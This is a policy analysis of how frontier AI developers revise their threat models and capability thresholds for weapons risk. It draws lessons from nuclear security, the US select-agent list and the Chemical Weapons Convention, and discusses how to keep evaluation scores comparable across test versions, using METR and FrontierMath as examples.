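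The Code could also go out of date. A statement published with the final text, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a request to the European Commission for a way to review and update the safety chapter regularly.

These duties apply to whichever document a company uses to comply, which may not be the one researchers follow. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the framework it wrote for compliance. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but the company addresses the statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. The law may therefore not require a company to publish a justification when it rewrites its better-known policy.

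The two kinds of document can also describe different harms. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, close to California's figures, while its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. Yet both use the same wording for the threshold for help to novices. If OpenAI published its reason for this, readers could tell whether the wording was always broad enough to cover the smaller harm or OpenAI has not yet adjusted it.

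### How OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic change their own rules

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, all of which provided for updates, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But a company can promise updates without saying what would trigger one.

| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Framework at least every 12 months; reports on the most capable models every six | Framework at least yearly; "periodic" threat modelling | Risk reports every three to six months; no interval for thresholds |
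| Unscheduled review | When the basis for accepting a model's risk weakens | When circumstances materially change a model's risk assessment | When a new model is significantly more capable or, for some risks, used only internally |
| Who handles changes | The legal team, from proposals by senior staff | The Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them |
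| Role of the board | Two boards or board committees see material updates | General oversight | Approves changes |

At OpenAI, senior staff, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The legal team runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight", but OpenAI doesn't specify whether either can reject them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. This leaves judgments about weapons to safety specialists, but the two documents could become inconsistent if the lawyers and the safety group don't coordinate.

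The examples OpenAI gives for its yearly assessment are changes in the law, AI capabilities and safeguards, incidents elsewhere in the industry, and new standards. None is geopolitical. If a war gave an armed group trained engineers, it is not clear that anyone at OpenAI would have to consider what this meant for the threat model.

OpenAI also allows itself to skip the six-monthly update of a model report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. This exception applies even if a change outside the model, such as weaker screening of synthetic DNA orders, has increased the risk from the model. Such a change might set off the trigger for a weakened risk assessment, but only if someone at the company were looking for it.

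More promisingly, OpenAI's procedure requires it to record why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasons "may no longer hold". These conditions could serve as revision triggers for the threat model. OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to publish them, although many could probably be public without helping an attacker. For example, OpenAI could announce that it would review its assumptions if a controlled trial showed that novices could complete a stage it had treated as a bottleneck.

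Meta tries to reduce the need for revision by starting from catastrophic outcomes, which it expects to change more slowly than AI capabilities. It holds workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and threat scenarios, then designs tests for any it finds. It also expects that changes in the threat landscape may bring new kinds of actors into scope. This order is sensible, but Meta doesn't say how often it holds the workshops, beyond calling them "periodic".

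Meta may also remove an outcome that no longer meets its criteria. One criterion is that nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Meta could therefore remove an outcome because specialised software or laboratory equipment had improved, but not because chatbots had. Publishing a notice of each removal would help test designers, because the danger might have grown even though general-purpose AI was no longer necessary.

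Too few people control Meta's procedure. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updating the framework, and assigns each model's risk rating together with the Chief AI Officer. Either of them can then approve the model's release. The same two people could change a threshold and decide whether a model had crossed it. Meta's board oversees regulatory compliance in general, but the framework gives it no specific vote on threshold changes.

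Anthropic separates these roles more clearly. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need the trust's agreement. Anthropic publishes the new version and a list of differences by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than California's 30-day deadline.

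Between its regular risk reports, Anthropic publishes an "off-cycle" analysis of an individual model when it publicly releases one that is significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes such an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose much greater risks from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automated research.

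Chemical and biological weapons appear only in the first situation. If Anthropic had an internal model that was far better at biology, it could wait until the release to publish an analysis. This is partly reasonable because outsiders can't ask an internal model for help. But someone could steal its weights, and the gap in the contractor filters showed that people without public access can also end up with fewer safeguards than planned. A 30-day analysis of large jumps in internal biology results would cover these risks with little extra work, and Anthropic could redact the details.

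Both situations also depend on Anthropic's own judgment that a model is "significantly" more capable or riskier. In the internal case, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that judgment, so a slow decision delays the deadline.

### Whether outsiders can demand a revision

None of these three procedures gives an outsider the right to demand a new threat model. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report. The reviewers can dispute the reasoning and recommend changes, normally within 30 days, but Anthropic can keep its threat model as it is. Another outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether the conclusions were right.

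Members of the public in California can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. For weapons misuse, an incident generally counts only once it has caused harm, so a near miss or a worrying new study wouldn't qualify. The state can fine a developer that violates its own framework, but a developer that reviews an outdated threat model every year and leaves it unchanged may not have violated the framework.

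The European Commission has more leverage. Since August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It could use a request for information to ask why a company still relied on an old assumption, and the company would have to take the question seriously. But the Commission would first have to notice the problem, and the request would not give it the right to rewrite the threat model.

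As a modest improvement, developers could agree to let a short list of outside bodies, such as AISI and established biosecurity institutes, submit evidence that a threat model is out of date. The developer would reply within, say, 60 days, explaining which part it had changed or why it had changed nothing, and would publish as much of the reply as it safely could. Companies would keep control of their thresholds and could still send dismissive answers, but they could no longer claim to be unaware of the evidence.

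## How nuclear security, pathogen control and the chemical weapons treaty revise fixed standards

Governments were revising fixed descriptions of threats long before AI companies wrote any. Guards at nuclear sites train to defeat a specified attacker, American laboratories need permission to keep listed pathogens, and chemical plants report on listed chemicals to international inspectors. Each standard has its own rules for revision, and each set has gone wrong in a different way.

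### The attacker a nuclear site must defeat

A design basis threat describes the attackers that a nuclear site's security must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons, skills and any help from insiders. The operator plans the site's fences, alarms and guard force around this description, and inspectors test them against it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to write a design basis threat, though its advice is not binding. Its *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, published in May 2021, starts from a national assessment that draws on intelligence, police information and open sources. Officials identify the adversaries who could cause unacceptable harm, group them into types, and adjust the result for policy reasons such as cost. They then fit it to particular sites and consult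 the organisations it affects.

Officials should not leave an attacker out of the threat description on the grounds that existing security would stop them. If they did, the operator might later remove that security, since no attacker in the description would require it. An AI company could make the same mistake by dropping a kind of actor from its threat model because its filters currently stop them, and then relaxing the filters. The IAEA also wants officials to record why they excluded an adversary and to reconsider if new information undermines the reason.

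Officials consider cost only after they have described the attackers. They then usually raise the attackers' assumed abilities out of caution, but may lower them after weighing costs against benefits. Because this adjustment is a separate step, anyone with access to the documents can see how much of a change came from evidence and how much from cost. Readers can rarely tell this from AI companies' changelogs.

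Some attackers are too strong for any operator to stop. The government therefore sets an upper limit on the design basis threat and takes the main responsibility for anything above it. AI companies have no such arrangement. Anthropic, for example, includes security against most states only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which does not settle who should protect a model from those states in the meantime.

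The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, with extra reviews after events such as an attack anywhere that changes the perceived threat, a change in law, or a new type of facility. An operator or a technical support organisation can also propose a review, an option outsiders lack with an AI company's threat model. A review need not lead to a revision. For sudden changes, the IAEA recommends that governments agree in advance on higher alert levels, each with its own extra security measures. Sites can then respond at once, while the description of the attacker stays the same until officials have had time to revise it properly.

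### How the US Department of Energy changed its threat after 2001

The US Department of Energy (DOE) keeps nuclear weapons material at sites run by contractors. In September 2001 those sites were preparing for the attackers described in a 1999 design basis threat. The attacks of 11 September suggested that attackers could come in larger groups, use bigger vehicle bombs and be more intent on mass casualties, and DOE officials soon recognised that the 1999 version was obsolete.

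*Nuclear Security* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that DOE sites then raised their alert level within hours, adding guards, heavier weapons and more vehicle searches. The IAEA now recommends this kind of preset response, and it gave DOE time to revise the threat that sites had to prepare for. But it cost each site between $18,000 and almost $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime, which would come to about $0.9 million to $10 million over a full year. Guards became tired and trained less, and most sites did not test whether the extra measures would stop a larger attack. One site had to put off buying weapons that its guards needed against armoured vehicles.

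The revision took 21 months. DOE normally based the threat it planned for on an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and that assessment arrived nine months late, in January 2003. DOE's procedure typically allowed 60 days for comments on a proposed policy and another 60 to resolve disagreements, and the department went through four drafts. Officials also argued about how large an attacking force to assume and whether they could afford to defend against it. Some called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could pay to meet.

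The new version, issued in May 2003, assumed more attackers than the 1999 one, but in most cases fewer than the intelligence agencies did. Only operations that handled complete nuclear weapons had to prepare for a force near the lower end of the agencies' range. Other sites with weapons material prepared for about as many attackers as DOE had assumed in the early 1980s.

DOE's security office defended the lower numbers. It said the agencies had described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while DOE was planning for the next five years inside the United States, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. GAO pointed out that the 2003 assessment, unlike the previous one, did not distinguish between attacks at home and abroad. A shorter planning period may have been reasonable, but officials at all levels told GAO that money had played a large role, so it is hard to know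 how much of the difference came from expert judgment.

GAO could make this comparison only because it had access to both classified documents. DOE had refused for a year to show it the drafts. An outside reviewer of an AI company's threat model would need similar access, ideally before the company settles on the final version.

#### Several revisions before sites could comply

DOE gave its sites until the end of fiscal year 2006 to meet the new threat, but most estimated that they would need two to five years. The covering memo was also confusing, because it said the new threat applied immediately but that much of the work would take place in 2005 and 2006. Many sites concluded that inspectors would judge them by the 1999 version until then. One site was planning new work with weapons material under security plans that did not meet even the 1999 version.

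In September 2003 DOE clarified that new operations had to comply at once, while existing ones had to report progress every quarter. AI companies could use a similar rule when they change a threshold. New models would have to meet the new wording immediately, and the company would publish a deadline for reassessing older ones.

By the time many sites could have met the 2003 version, DOE had replaced it.

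| Revision | What changed | Deadline for sites |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | More attackers than in 1999, with different numbers for different sites | End of fiscal year 2006 |
| October 2004 | A larger threat | October 2008 |
| November 2005 | Fewer attackers for most sites, according to POGO | 2008 |
| 2007 | Further substantial changes, according to POGO | Not reported |
| 2008 | Some requirements reduced, and a new name for the policy | Not reported |

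DOE adopted the larger threat in 2004 after criticism from GAO, pressure from Congress and a new review of intelligence. In *Nuclear Security* (2005), GAO doubted that DOE would finish the necessary work by October 2008. DOE's planned elite guard force, for example, was still only a concept. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, reported in 2007 that fewer than half of 11 sites would meet the deadline. POGO was campaigning to move the material to fewer sites, so it had a reason to emphasise the delays, but it drew partly on an unreleased GAO briefing.

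DOE had meanwhile decided that its usual policy process was too slow. GAO records that the Deputy Secretary of Energy began to issue new threat definitions and guidance as directives. This avoided the delay of a 21-month revision, but sites still needed two to five years to comply. A site that started hiring guards for the 2004 threat could have found a year later that it needed fewer. In the formula for the best interval between revisions, this burden on sites is the part of the cost C that falls on people other than those revising the standard.

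Nobody has published a figure for the cost of the repeated changes. In 2004 DOE had no official estimate even for the first revision, and its early budget data were poor because most sites had not yet worked out what they needed. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) reports that the physical security budget for the nuclear weapons sites roughly doubled, from about $360 million in fiscal year 2001 to $728 million in 2008. The later requirements called for major investment, but the budget also covered ordinary guarding and was not adjusted for inflation, so the increase does not show how much sites could have saved with fewer revisions.

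Observers also disagree about why DOE relaxed the policy in 2008. GAO attributes the change to updated intelligence about what attackers could do. The trade journalist George Lobsenz wrote that DOE and Congress had balked at the cost of the earlier increases. These explanations may both be true, but the public can't check them because the documents are classified. Readers of an AI company's changelog usually can't check the reasons for a revision either.

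### The American list of controlled pathogens

The US government controls dangerous pathogens and toxins through a list of "select agents". A laboratory that keeps one must register with the government, accept inspections and give access only to people who have passed a federal security check. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the health and agriculture departments to review their parts of the list at least every two years.

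Scientists at the health and agriculture departments develop most of the proposed changes. The departments publish their proposals, and anyone can comment before the rule is final. For human diseases, the law requires the health department to consider how badly an agent affects people, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. The agriculture department also considers the effect on the trade in animals and crops.

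Under these criteria, an agent can become less worrying even if the agent itself doesn't change. For example, a good vaccine reduces the harm from an attack, which weakens the case for strict controls. The harm in an AI threat model also depends on vaccines and treatments, so developers could include them in their reviews too.

When the government lists an agent, a laboratory that already works with it must register or get rid of its stocks. Large institutions can usually afford the secure rooms and paperwork, but a small university group may switch to another subject, and the work it stops may include research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Removing an agent from the list makes such work easier, although laboratories that destroyed their collections cannot resume where they left off.

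The two-year review has not produced a new list every two years. The departments asked for comments on possible changes in March 2020, published proposals in January 2024 and issued final rules at the end of that year, almost five years after asking for comments. The rules removed from the list a group of bacteria that infect livestock, after researchers complained that the controls made it hard to test vaccines on large animals. California's yearly review of AI frameworks could have the same weakness, because a duty to review does not include a deadline for deciding.

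The government can add an agent much faster than it can remove one. In November 2021, the health department added certain laboratory-made coronaviruses through a rule that took effect immediately, and invited comments afterwards. This makes sense when a delay could be dangerous, but slow removal means that unnecessary controls can last for years. An AI developer that tightens its filters quickly should therefore set a date for checking whether they block too much legitimate research.

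### The chemical weapons treaty and what its lists leave out

A list of pathogens cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with the same problem for chemicals by combining lists with a much broader ban.

The lists, known as schedules, set out what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers those with some, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in large quantities. A factory may make a Schedule 3 chemical by the tonne for ordinary products, as long as its government declares the production.

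The treaty bans chemical weapons whether or not its schedules list the chemicals used. Article II defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A newly invented poison is therefore banned as soon as somebody makes it to use as a weapon.

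#### Why the first additions took until 2019

Any member state can propose a change to the schedules. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, evaluates the proposal within 60 days, and the organisation's Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any member objects, a conference of all the members decides. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the members are notified.

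The procedure could produce a result within about a year, but members added nothing to the schedules for more than two decades. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family that had been publicly known since the 1990s but was not covered by the schedules. Governments had several reasons not to list it. Reliable information was scarce, a new entry would have revealed which chemicals to look at, and the general purpose criterion already banned their use as weapons.

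The Salisbury poisoning weakened the case for secrecy. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions to the treaty's list of scheduled chemicals in October 2018, and Russia, which denied British accusations that it was responsible for the attack, made its own proposal. The members adopted changes based on both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 27 months after the attack. Until then, the nerve agent was illegal as a weapon, but governments did not have to declare it as they do scheduled chemicals.

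#### What AI developers could copy

AI developers could also combine a broad rule with a narrower list. The rule would forbid help with any biological or chemical weapon, and the list would specify which requests the filters should detect automatically. Researchers could then test the filters against a stable list, while developers could still respond to threats that are not on it.

The toxin projects in Anthropic's September 2026 report show why a rule based on purpose would help. They fell outside a threat model about novices and known weapons, but such a rule would have covered them if the scientists were making weapons. However, a filter cannot apply a rule about intentions when its only input is a technical question.

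The treaty reduces this difficulty because its test also covers the types and quantities of chemicals. A company that stores a large amount of a poison with no plausible industrial use for it is suspect, whatever it says about its intentions. An AI company could similarly compare a customer's requests with the project the customer has described. A researcher who claims to be developing a medicine but repeatedly asks how to make a compound more harmful would warrant closer review. Such requests are weaker evidence than a chemical stockpile, because they may be incomplete and the customer can spread them over several accounts.

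### Where the comparison with AI fails

These regimes deal with threats that usually change over years. A company that releases a model every month or two would release about 10 to 21 models in the time DOE took to revise one document. AI developers therefore need a faster timetable, but they can still respond quickly with temporary measures and revise the description of the threat more slowly, as those regimes do. A company can also change a filter across its whole service much faster than a nuclear site can build a wall or train guards.

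Tests of nuclear security are also more settled. DOE stages mock attacks in which a trained team tries to get past a site's guards, which tests much of the defence at once. Nobody can do the equivalent for a biological weapon, and the laboratory trials of AI cover only some of the stages. But established tests can also be poor imitations of the real threat. Of the 105 guards GAO interviewed at five sites, 84 had taken part in a mock attack, and only 46 of those 84 considered the exercises even somewhat realistic. DOE's sites do at least share a broadly agreed method that inspectors can criticise and improve.

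These three regimes differ most from AI in who writes the standard. Governments decide which attackers a nuclear site must defeat, which pathogens a laboratory must register and which chemicals a country must declare. The organisations that bear the costs can comment and lobby, and DOE's own budget clearly affected the threat it told sites to plan for, but a contractor or laboratory cannot rewrite the rules. AI developers write their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether their models have crossed them.

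DOE's nuclear weapons sites briefly moved closer to the AI companies' arrangement. Between 2009 and 2012, the part of DOE that runs them gave its contractors more authority to make security decisions and accept risks. Federal officials did fewer inspections and relied more on the contractors' self-assessments. Officials and contractors reported some savings and less time spent on unnecessary procedures.

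In July 2012, three trespassers broke into the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the area next to one of the country's most important nuclear weapons facilities. GAO reports that DOE and its weapons agency later blamed the breach partly on some of the changes at Y-12, and also on failures to maintain equipment and respond properly to alarms. The agency then began to restore the DOE security rules it had replaced. One breach does not prove that self-assessment always fails, and sites had applied the changes in different ways. But Y-12 still had federal inspectors who could return and a threat description written by the government. An AI company that relaxes its own threshold and checks its own compliance has neither, unless it invites outsiders in or a law requires it to.

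## Keeping results comparable across versions

Each time DOE replaced its design basis threat, sites had to work out how much of their earlier preparation still counted. Researchers have to do the same with earlier results when an AI company rewrites a threat model or a test. The company can make this easier by changing only what needs to change and by testing some of the same AI models before and after the revision.

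### Three layers that change at different speeds

A developer could divide its threat model into three layers. The core consists of the harm, the classes of actor and the stages of the pathway, and should rarely change. The settings are the baseline year, the amount of uplift that counts as too much, and the tools that analysts assume the actor has. The developer would change these only at a review. The details, such as test questions and filter rules, can change at any time.

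| Threat | Core | Settings | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | An attack that could kill thousands; a novice with a science degree; planning, obtaining materials, production, release | Tools of 2021; an uplift of 8 percentage points; a chatbot and free software | Harmless stand-in laboratory tasks; filter rules for practical troubleshooting |
| Chemical | An attack that could kill a hundred; a small group with some technical training; planning, obtaining controlled ingredients, production in quantity, delivery | Tools of 2021; an uplift of 5 points; a chatbot, free software and today's controls on ingredients | Questions on safe stand-in compounds; filter rules for requests about controlled ingredients |

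The entries are invented. The chemical row has its own core because the harm, the actor and the hardest stage may all differ from those in the biological row. In that case, a company that copied the biological core would be testing for the wrong attack.

A developer needs to justify the amount of uplift it chooses. Otherwise, it can change the amount at each review to suit its next model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and then use that limit to help set capability thresholds. Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

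Suppose the core states that a novice using the model should have at most a 1% chance of completing both planning and production, and studies estimate the chance of completing production at 2%. The developer can then accept a success rate of up to 50% in planning, since 0.5 × 0.02 is 1%. If a later study finds that 5% of novices complete production, the limit for planning falls to 20%. The setting has changed a lot, but readers can see why, and the harm, the actor and the stages are the same.

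Koessler and colleagues want such limits to inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. They also warn that a company with a numerical limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

A developer can keep the core fixed and still largely follow the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which tells companies to update threat models for hacking continuously, including their key assumptions. Most news about attackers' techniques affects only the details or the settings. If an incident reveals a kind of actor that the core leaves out, the developer can add a class beside the existing ones. Earlier results then still hold for the actors they covered, whereas rewriting an existing class would make it unclear what those results mean.

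Changes to the details can accidentally alter the core. If test designers replace easy questions with ones that only a specialist can understand, they have in effect changed the actor, even though the text of the core is the same. They could check by giving both sets of questions to similar groups of novices without AI. If the novices do much worse on the new set, the change should wait for a review.

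### Converting scores with a bridge

A new set of questions may also be harder, so that a score of 50 no longer means what it did. Bridging deals with this by running the same models on both the old and new versions. This is easier with AI than with school exams, because few students could sit every version. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that every model can answer every question, so the models can link one set of questions to another.

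In a hypothetical example, a developer runs models A and B on both the old and new versions of a test, but a newer model, C, only on the new version. The developer's threshold on the old version was 60.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 |
| Model B | 55 | 48 |
| Model C | 65 (converted) | 60 |
| Threshold | 60 | 54 (converted) |

From A to B, the old score rises by 15 points and the new one by 18, so each old point is worth 18/15, or 1.2, new points. Multiplying A's old score by 1.2 gives 48, which is 18 more than its new score of 30. The conversion is therefore:

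*New score = 1.2 × old score − 18*

The old threshold of 60 becomes 1.2 × 60 − 18, or 54, on the new test. C's score of 60 on the new test is equivalent to (60 + 18)/1.2, or 65, on the old one, so C is over the threshold on either version. If the developer had kept 60 as the threshold for the new test, a model that scored 57 would have passed as safe, although its equivalent score on the old test, 62.5, is over the threshold.

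Two models are too few for a real conversion. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so nothing in the data would reveal an error. If B had scored 51 on the new test by luck instead of 48, the formula would have been 1.4 × old − 26, and the converted threshold would have been 58, four points higher.

The threshold and model C also lie outside the 40 to 55 range that A and B cover. The formula cannot hold everywhere, since it converts a perfect 100 on the old test to 102 on the new one. Developers should therefore choose bridge models that score on both sides of the threshold. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, warn that an error in a conversion can affect every examinee's score. Here, such an error would misplace the threshold for every later model.

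#### When no conversion is valid

A formula can always convert a score on one test into a score on another, even when the two tests measure different things. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes how testers can link two school exams through a shorter third exam, which must have the same content as the other two. By the same reasoning, no formula can meaningfully convert a score for written advice into a score for operating biological software, because one model might be excellent at the first and poor at the second, and the next model might be the reverse.

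A conversion also fails if the old test is saturated. If A and B had both scored 99 on the old version, their new scores of 50 and 70 would show that they differ, but converting those to old scores would lose the difference. Refusals can also distort a conversion, because if a model refuses far more questions on one version, the bridge partly measures its safeguards.

Human trials are harder to bridge, because a novice who has done the old tasks will be better prepared for the new ones. Researchers could instead use the same AI models and randomly assign some participants to the old tasks and others to the new. Each group would need participants with and without AI, so the total number would roughly double. That would probably be too expensive for a trial as large as the one in 2025, and bridging only the stage that changed would be more realistic.

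### What happened when METR changed its tasks

METR has published one of the best-documented comparisons of results across versions of a test. The test estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision in January that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR also replaced the program that runs the tests.

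It re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. The results for four of them show that the change was uneven.

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

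Progress looked faster on the new version because estimates for the weakest models fell and those for the strongest rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shrank from 165 days to 131. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 16-fold on the old version and 59-fold on the new one. Combining GPT-4's old value with GPT-5's new one would give a 25-fold increase, which matches neither version.

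METR also tried to separate the effect of the new program from that of the new tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks in both programs, and two did significantly better in the old program. But three models had nearly the same horizons on the new tasks in both programs, so METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that having a better test justifies a slight change in what it measures.

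The other 19 models kept only their old values. Some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software around them, and others were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. For its trend since 2019, METR combined old values for the three earliest models with new values for later ones. The resulting doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but the two trends were bound to agree to some extent because they share the three earliest points.

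Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two versions using seven models that had horizon values on both. Each doubling of the old horizon corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase in the new one. The 95% interval ran from about 2.0 to 2.6, so the new version probably widens the differences between models, but by an uncertain amount. Seven models are enough to reliably detect only a distortion of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models, if their scores scattered as they did here.

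Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he calls his sample sizes illustrative. Still, 31 models is more than most developers could supply from their own recent releases. AISI has tested more than 30 systems, so a public body like it could keep a shared panel of older models for bridging. Developers would have to keep those models available to testers after public withdrawal. METR tried its new tasks on two older models shortly before they became unavailable, but it could not do this for all the older models.

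#### The correction of March 2026

About five weeks later METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which had made the curves relating task length to success slightly too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The mistake was in the analysis, so METR could recalculate the horizons from runs it already had. A developer can do the same if it stores its raw results and not just the final scores. Otherwise it would have to test everything again, including models that may no longer exist.

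METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* logs the correction under 3 March and still provides both the 1.0 and 1.1 results. But the corrected figures are also called 1.1, so readers must check whether a 1.1 figure dates from before or after that day. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It could add longer tasks, but it would have no reliable earlier measurements of the strongest models to compare the new results with.

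### How Epoch corrected a faulty test

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, needed a larger repair. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The old version is still online.

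Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked similarly on the corrected set but all scored higher. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 50% on the old version of the easier problems, and a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists it at 82% on the new version. The two runs may have used different settings, so the corrections may not explain all 32 points. But if a developer had set a safety threshold at 60% on the old version, the model would have crossed it on the new version without becoming more capable. The corrections would have mattered little to anyone who needed only the ranking.

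Epoch AI fixed smaller faults with less re-testing. The changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems found in January 2026. The automatic grader was wrong on one, so Epoch regraded the stored answers. The other problem contained an error, so Epoch ran the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10%. Epoch also fixed a public sample problem but left the scores unchanged because the sample was only illustrative. Developers could do the same for biological tests, re-running a changed question only on models close enough to the threshold for the result to matter.

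### Version numbers, redlines and notice

Besides the questions, a score depends on the model, the test and its version, the prompting, the computing budget, the scorer and the date, according to Costa. In November 2025, for example, Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with on FrontierMath, assigned a new version number and re-ran some recent strong models. Epoch has also raised the version number for routine software upgrades.

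A threat model could have a version number with one part for each of its three layers. A move from 2.3.5 to 2.3.6 would mean that only details had changed, 2.4.0 would mean new settings, and 3.0.0 would mean a new core. Researchers could then tell from the number whether a revision affected their study. Anthropic's version numbers don't work this way. Version 3.3 of its policy changed the actor and the harm in the threshold for novel weapons, while version 3.4 changed neither weapons threshold, yet both raised the version number by the same amount.

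A published redline marks every deleted and added word, so readers can find changes that a summary leaves out. However, a reader could see that "significantly help" had become "functionally substitute" without knowing, from the redline alone, whether any model would now get a different result. A developer should therefore also publish the bridge scores and its judgment of older models under both wordings.

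Advance notice would help studies that are already running. Epoch gave users a month's warning that FrontierMath scores would change. A developer could give three months' notice of new settings and longer notice of a new core. The 2025 laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, so three months' notice would have let its participants finish, but would not have covered the months of planning before the trial or the analysis afterwards.

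A three-month notice period could also delay protection if the old threshold has become dangerously lax. The developer should strengthen its safeguards at once, and it can keep reporting results against the old wording until the notice period ends. Loosening a threshold is never that urgent, so a developer has no good reason to skip the notice period when it does so.

### Warning levels before the threshold

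Even with perfectly comparable scores, a developer may not know whether a model has crossed a threshold for making a weapon. Nobody can ethically test the whole pathway, so even a developer acting in good faith can nearly always point to a stage where evidence is missing and conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. As a result, the developer may not be required to act on strong evidence about one stage.

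Intermediate warning levels would attach a consequence to that partial evidence. Several companies' thresholds for hacking already have tiers, such as medium, high and critical. The Frontier Model Forum says these tiers trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. For biological weapons, the levels could follow the stages in the core, as in this invented scheme.

| Level | Finding | Response |
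|---|---|---|
| First warning | Novices with AI succeed at one stage at least twice as often as those without | Study the next-hardest stage and monitor related requests |
| Second warning | A repeat study confirms this, and the same happens at another stage | Extend the filters to both stages |
| Threshold | The model gives novices significant help across the whole pathway | Apply every safeguard that the framework requires |

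In the 2025 laboratory trial, 69% of novices with AI succeeded at the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of those without, a difference too small to reach the first warning. The study of novices at computers would have reached it, because accuracy more than tripled, but only if the core counted analysis at a computer as a stage. The developer would then have had to respond to that result, even though nobody had shown that a novice could finish the pathway.

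More levels also create more false alarms. If each of four stages has a 5% probability of a false warning by chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Requiring a repeat study before the second warning keeps a single chance result from leading to stricter filters. A company might also settle for the second warning and never conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's move from four levels to two shows that companies also care about simplicity. Most could probably apply no more than two warnings before each threshold consistently.

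#### Where the idea of signposts comes from

The practice of deciding in advance which findings will matter comes from planning under uncertainty. In 1993 James Dewar and colleagues at RAND published assumption-based planning, a method developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, pick out those that could fail, and name signposts, which are events that would indicate an assumption is failing.

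Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave applied this approach to public policy in a 2001 paper on adaptive policies. They distinguished the signpost (the information officials monitor) from the trigger (the value at which they act), and wanted officials to prepare the response beforehand. In the invented scheme above, the signpost is the success rate at a stage, the trigger is a doubling, and the table gives the response. This goes further than a revision trigger that only starts a review, because the company has already committed to a response.

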